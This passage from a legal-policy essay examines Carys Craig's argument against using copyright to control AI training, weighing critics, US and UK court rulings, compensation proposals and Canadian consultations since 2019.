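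British courts have rarely applied the rule. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, the judge held that the programmer was the author of the images on the screen, not the player, whose input wasn't artistic. With a Midjourney picture, it is harder to say whether the company or the user who types the prompt makes the arrangements for the work. The rule also fits badly with the modern British test of originality. A work must be the author's own intellectual creation, which seems to require a human author, but the rule covers works that have none. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the UK government said it would prefer to abolish the rule unless someone could show that it was beneficial.

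## Why Craig opposes using copyright to control AI training

Craig and Kerr denied that a machine can be an author, because it isn't addressing anyone. Craig thinks it can't be an audience either. She made this argument in *The AI-Copyright Challenge*, her chapter for Abbott's handbook, and concluded that training AI on protected works doesn't infringe copyright. In *The AI-Copyright Trap*, posted online in August 2024 and published in 2025, she argued that legislators shouldn't make such training an infringement, because stronger copyright would do artists little good and would harm the public.

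### Can a machine read a novel?

To train a language model, a developer collects copies of a huge number of texts and splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more likely next time. Lawyers usually class this as text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works to extract patterns and information.

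Craig accepts that developers make copies during training, but she argues that the purpose of those copies matters. An author has copyright in a novel because it communicates something to readers, and nobody reads the copies in a training set. The model learns which words tend to follow which, and nobody owns that information. Craig told the Commons committee that "meaning becomes math", and in her view the developer is therefore not using the novel as a novel.

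The best reply is *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024), by the American law professor Robert Brauneis. He names Craig among the scholars he is answering and says they conflate different meanings of "expression". If it means the author's choice and order of words, a model does use it, which is why the clerk is a poor comparison. If using expression means copying enough to produce something substantially similar, most AI output doesn't do that, but neither does most of what novelists write after years of reading, and they still paid for many of the books. Brauneis argues that machines differ from people only in that they feel nothing when they read. He doesn't see why that should justify better terms for machines, since copyright protects books for what they teach as well as for the pleasure they give.

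This is a serious problem for Craig. A chemistry textbook that helps a model explain chemistry serves much of the purpose its author wrote it for. However, students buy or borrow textbooks and don't need a licence to learn from them. The comparison with human learners therefore supports making developers buy the books they use for training, which is much less than most copyright owners want.

Canadian law is another obstacle. Craig concedes that the *SODRAC* ruling can be read to cover every copy that lasts more than a moment. The Copyright Act excuses some temporary copies made in a technological process, but only while the process lasts, and developers may keep a dataset for years. The Canadian Federation of Library Associations (CFLA, 2025) complained that researchers can't tell from the Act whether training on a given dataset is legal.

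### Memorization

Craig also told the committee that an AI system in training "does not memorize or reproduce the works it processes". This is wrong as a general statement. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, say a model has memorized a work when someone can extract a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it. They agree that models mostly generalize, but they argue that a model that has memorized a book contains a copy of it, much as a compressed file does, even though anyone inspecting the model sees only numbers.

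How often this happens depends on the model and the work. Brauneis cites an attack on image generators that produced 94 near-identical copies of training images in 175 million targeted attempts. By contrast, in 2025 Cooper and other researchers found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. They counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model would reproduce it at least half the time when given the text before it.

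Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because the model didn't store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of German song lyrics, which the chatbot could repeat almost word for word.

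Craig can give up the factual claim and keep most of her theory. A copy stored in a model's weights has no audience until someone extracts it, and she accepts that copyright applies at that point. "If the outputs of generative AI are substantially similar" to works in the training set, she said in AI lab TL;DR's *The Copyright Trap and AI Policy*, they infringe, and distributing them brings liability under existing law. In *AI and Copyright* (2021), she left open whether the company or the user who typed the prompt is liable. This argument is weaker when companies such as Meta publish their models' weights, because doing so gives the public any copies the weights contain.

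### Fair dealing and the American rulings

If training does involve copying that owners control, Craig says it is usually fair dealing for research. In *CCH*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that lawyers who copy rulings to advise paying clients are doing research, so a developer's profit motive doesn't rule out fair dealing. The court also held that a user doesn't lose the defence just because the owner would have sold a licence.

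*AI training copies blessed as fair use by U.S. court*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Smart & Biggar, notes that Canadian courts have tended to look at the end user's purpose. Song previews counted as research because shoppers used them to decide what to buy. It is less clear how a court would treat a chatbot whose users want birthday poems as well as help with chemistry. Fairness is a harder question than purpose, because developers copy whole works and a court would have to decide whether competition from AI output counts as an effect of the copying.

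American judges have disagreed about that. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and compared the model to a person who reads the classics and then writes in a blend of their styles. He reached Craig's result by treating the machine as a reader, which she says it isn't. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware had rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a rival, non-generative search tool.

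Craig told the committee that a Canadian exception for training would match the emerging American case law. *Bartz* supports that claim, but *Kadrey* supports it much less.

### Three routes into the copyright trap

Craig uses the term "copyright trap" for the belief that copyright is the best way to protect human creators from AI. She thinks people arrive at this belief from three familiar ideas.

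One idea Craig rejects is that anything valuable must have an owner. On this view, a company that profits from a dataset must have taken something from the people whose work is in it. The Canadian writer Drew Hayden Taylor told CBC News that this was "literally taking the milk out of my cereal bowl". Craig answers that Taylor still has his books and can still sell them, and that every culture depends on people benefiting from work they didn't pay for. This repeats her earlier criticism of Locke. She also has a practical concern. Copyright covers a photograph of a patient's wound as well as a novel, so a rule that let novelists refuse data mining would also apply to the material that researchers use to detect tumours or to look for discrimination in immigration rulings.

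Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, has made the strongest case for the other side. In a 2023 paper, *AI Art and its Impact on Artists*, she and her co-authors agreed with Craig that image generators aren't artists, but described lost jobs, imitation of artists' styles and damage to their reputations, and called for a ban on training without consent. CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026), based on conversations with more than a dozen artists, reported that AI-generated images were still taking business from them. Craig doesn't deny these harms, but she says they come from competition, and that copyright has never protected anyone's style or guaranteed anyone a market. Artists may still lose their income, so the strength of her answer depends on the remedies she offers in place of copyright.

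Craig also rejects the assumption that copying is wrong in itself. She argues that people learn by copying, and that it makes little sense to regulate an industry by counting copies no one will ever look at.

Amanda Levendowski, a law professor, has a good counterargument. Courts deciding fair use already give credit for a technology's public benefits, so she suggests that they should also consider its public harms. She calls copyright "a really robust hammer", and using it doesn't require new legislation from Parliament or Congress. Craig replies that narrowing fair use would weaken a limit on copyright that protects everyone else from corporate owners. She also relies on Levendowski's earlier argument that fear of lawsuits pushes developers towards old or easily licensed material and makes their systems more biased. If developers could use only books old enough to be out of copyright, Craig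 told the Canadian Bar Association, "there go all the women". This is a good reason not to restrict the data, but data scraped freely from the web might still be unfair to women.

Finally, Craig thinks the record is against the idea that copyright supports struggling artists, since creators have become poorer while legislators have spent decades expanding it. The publishers and labels that hold the rights are now selling archives to AI companies. Reddit's users don't get a share when Reddit licenses their posts. Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun, two law professors who want developers to pay, leave open whether the money should go to authors or to copyright owners. Craig thinks this question can't be left for later, because the answer determines whether artists get any of the money.

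### Consent, credit and compensation

Many artists' groups ask AI developers for "consent, credit and compensation". Craig says the slogan began as guidance for fashion and textile companies that used the traditional designs of Indigenous peoples and local communities. She thinks such communities have a much stronger claim to these than everyone who has ever posted a photograph.

Craig's main objection is that AI models are trained on too many works for developers to trace every owner. The first release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, needed 2.3 billion images. Finding the owner of a single old photograph can take weeks, and a developer would also have to trace the photographer to give credit. Gebru has replied that nobody would let a restaurant serve food without knowing what was in it. Craig finds this "quite compelling" as an argument for disclosure, but says food labels protect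 the person eating, not the farmer's right to be paid.

If AI companies paid a hypothetical $1 billion into a fund to compensate the owners of those 2.3 billion images, each image would earn about 43 cents before administrative costs. An illustrator with 200 pictures in the dataset would receive about $87.

The *Bartz* settlement compensated copyright owners for piracy rather than training, so it is weak evidence of the opposite. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup had already held that this wasn't fair use, although the training was. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so Anthropic had good reason to settle. The payment per book was high partly because few books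 qualified. Owners had to have registered the copyright in the United States in time, which would have shut out many Canadian authors. Spread over all seven million files, the same money would have come to about $214 a file.

Still, Craig's objection is weaker for books than for pictures from the web. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence to train AI. A publisher knows who its authors are and how to pay them. Licensing can therefore pay some authors a useful amount, but it seems unlikely to do much for illustrators.

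Pasquale and Sun want to let copyright owners opt out and make AI companies pay those who don't. They point out that artists now see copyright as one of the few ways left to hold a very concentrated industry to account. Craig expects copyright to concentrate the industry further, because Google can afford licences that a university or a start-up can't. The $1.5 billion settlement supports her, since few companies could pay that much and carry on. It also supports Pasquale and Sun, because writers had never got that much money from an AI company under any other kind of law.

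Martin Senftleben, a Dutch copyright scholar, has a proposal that avoids most of these difficulties. In an article published alongside Craig's in Chicago-Kent Law Review's *AI Disrupting Law* (2025), he proposed that developers should train freely and pay a levy once they sell a system whose output competes with human work. Nobody would have to trace 2.3 billion owners, and small research projects would owe nothing. Craig's objections to licensing hardly apply to this plan, though she could still object that collecting societies, which would probably distribute the money, have not always been generous to artists.

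### What Craig would do instead

Craig would address each harm through the law that deals with it, using privacy law for personal data, competition law for the power of large companies, and labour law for creative workers' jobs. She suggests taxing technology companies properly and spending some of the money on the arts, and she mentions a universal basic income for artists and everyone else who is struggling.

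The case for labour law is fairly strong. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI by striking in 2023, without needing new copyright legislation. But they had a union and an employer to bargain with, unlike a freelance illustrator whose clients have switched to Midjourney.

Arts funding would reach more people, and Canada already has a small version of it. The federally funded Public Lending Right program pays authors whose books are in public libraries but gives them no power to stop a library from lending. A similar fund paid for by a tax on AI companies would look a lot like Senftleben's levy, except that Senftleben thinks developers owe authors the money for using their work, whereas Craig would treat it as public support for culture. That difference might not matter to an illustrator who would be paid either way. Basic income is much less likely to be adopted. Artists who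 are losing work now can reasonably complain that Craig is asking them to give up a legal claim in exchange for programs that don't exist.

### Canadian policy since 2019

Canada once seemed likely to adopt Craig's position. In 2019 a Commons committee reviewing the Copyright Act recommended an exception for "informational analysis", its term for text and data mining. Few witnesses opposed it, though one publisher, Brush Education, objected that it would turn authors and publishers into unpaid suppliers to technology companies.

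The government didn't act on the recommendation and instead held a consultation in 2021. A group of 14 scholars, including Craig and Amani, asked for an exception that would cover both commercial and non-commercial mining, let people keep and share the copies, and prevent owners from overriding it by contract. They also wanted Parliament to make the list of fair dealing purposes open-ended by adding the words "such as". Craig joined a second submission with researchers from other countries. By then the creative industries firmly opposed any exception.

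When the government consulted again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it asked what level of payment would be appropriate for using a work in data mining. Craig (2024), in *Canada's Changing AI-Copyright Policy Discourse*, objected that it should first have asked whether any payment was due. The consultation paper also referred to a right of creators to be "adequately remunerated", which she said the Copyright Act doesn't contain. She saw Canada drifting towards the European Union's approach, under which anyone may mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner opts out. Owners can't opt out of mining done for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

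A union local representing animation workers described the issue differently in a submission to the *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, run by the federal industry department (ISED). It said its members had become producers of training data "by no choice of our own". The data included pictures they had made for studios as well as their own art. Studios typically own the copyright in work that their employees make, so a right to refuse training would often belong to the employer. Craig makes this point about who benefits, but the workers drew the opposite conclusion from it.

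In March 2026 Craig asked the Commons industry committee to return to the 2019 recommendation, saying that the problem in Canada was uncertainty rather than illegality. The national AI strategy in June did not address copyright, so the uncertainty remained. *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that media and arts organisations pressed the government to take a position. In the same few weeks the government introduced a privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*), so it was at least acting on one of the alternatives Craig prefers.

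A court may settle the question before Parliament does. The Canadian Press and other news organisations, including the *Toronto Star* and the CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024 for using their articles. OpenAI argued that the case should not be heard in Ontario. In November 2025 a judge ruled that most of it could go ahead, but did not decide whether training infringes copyright.
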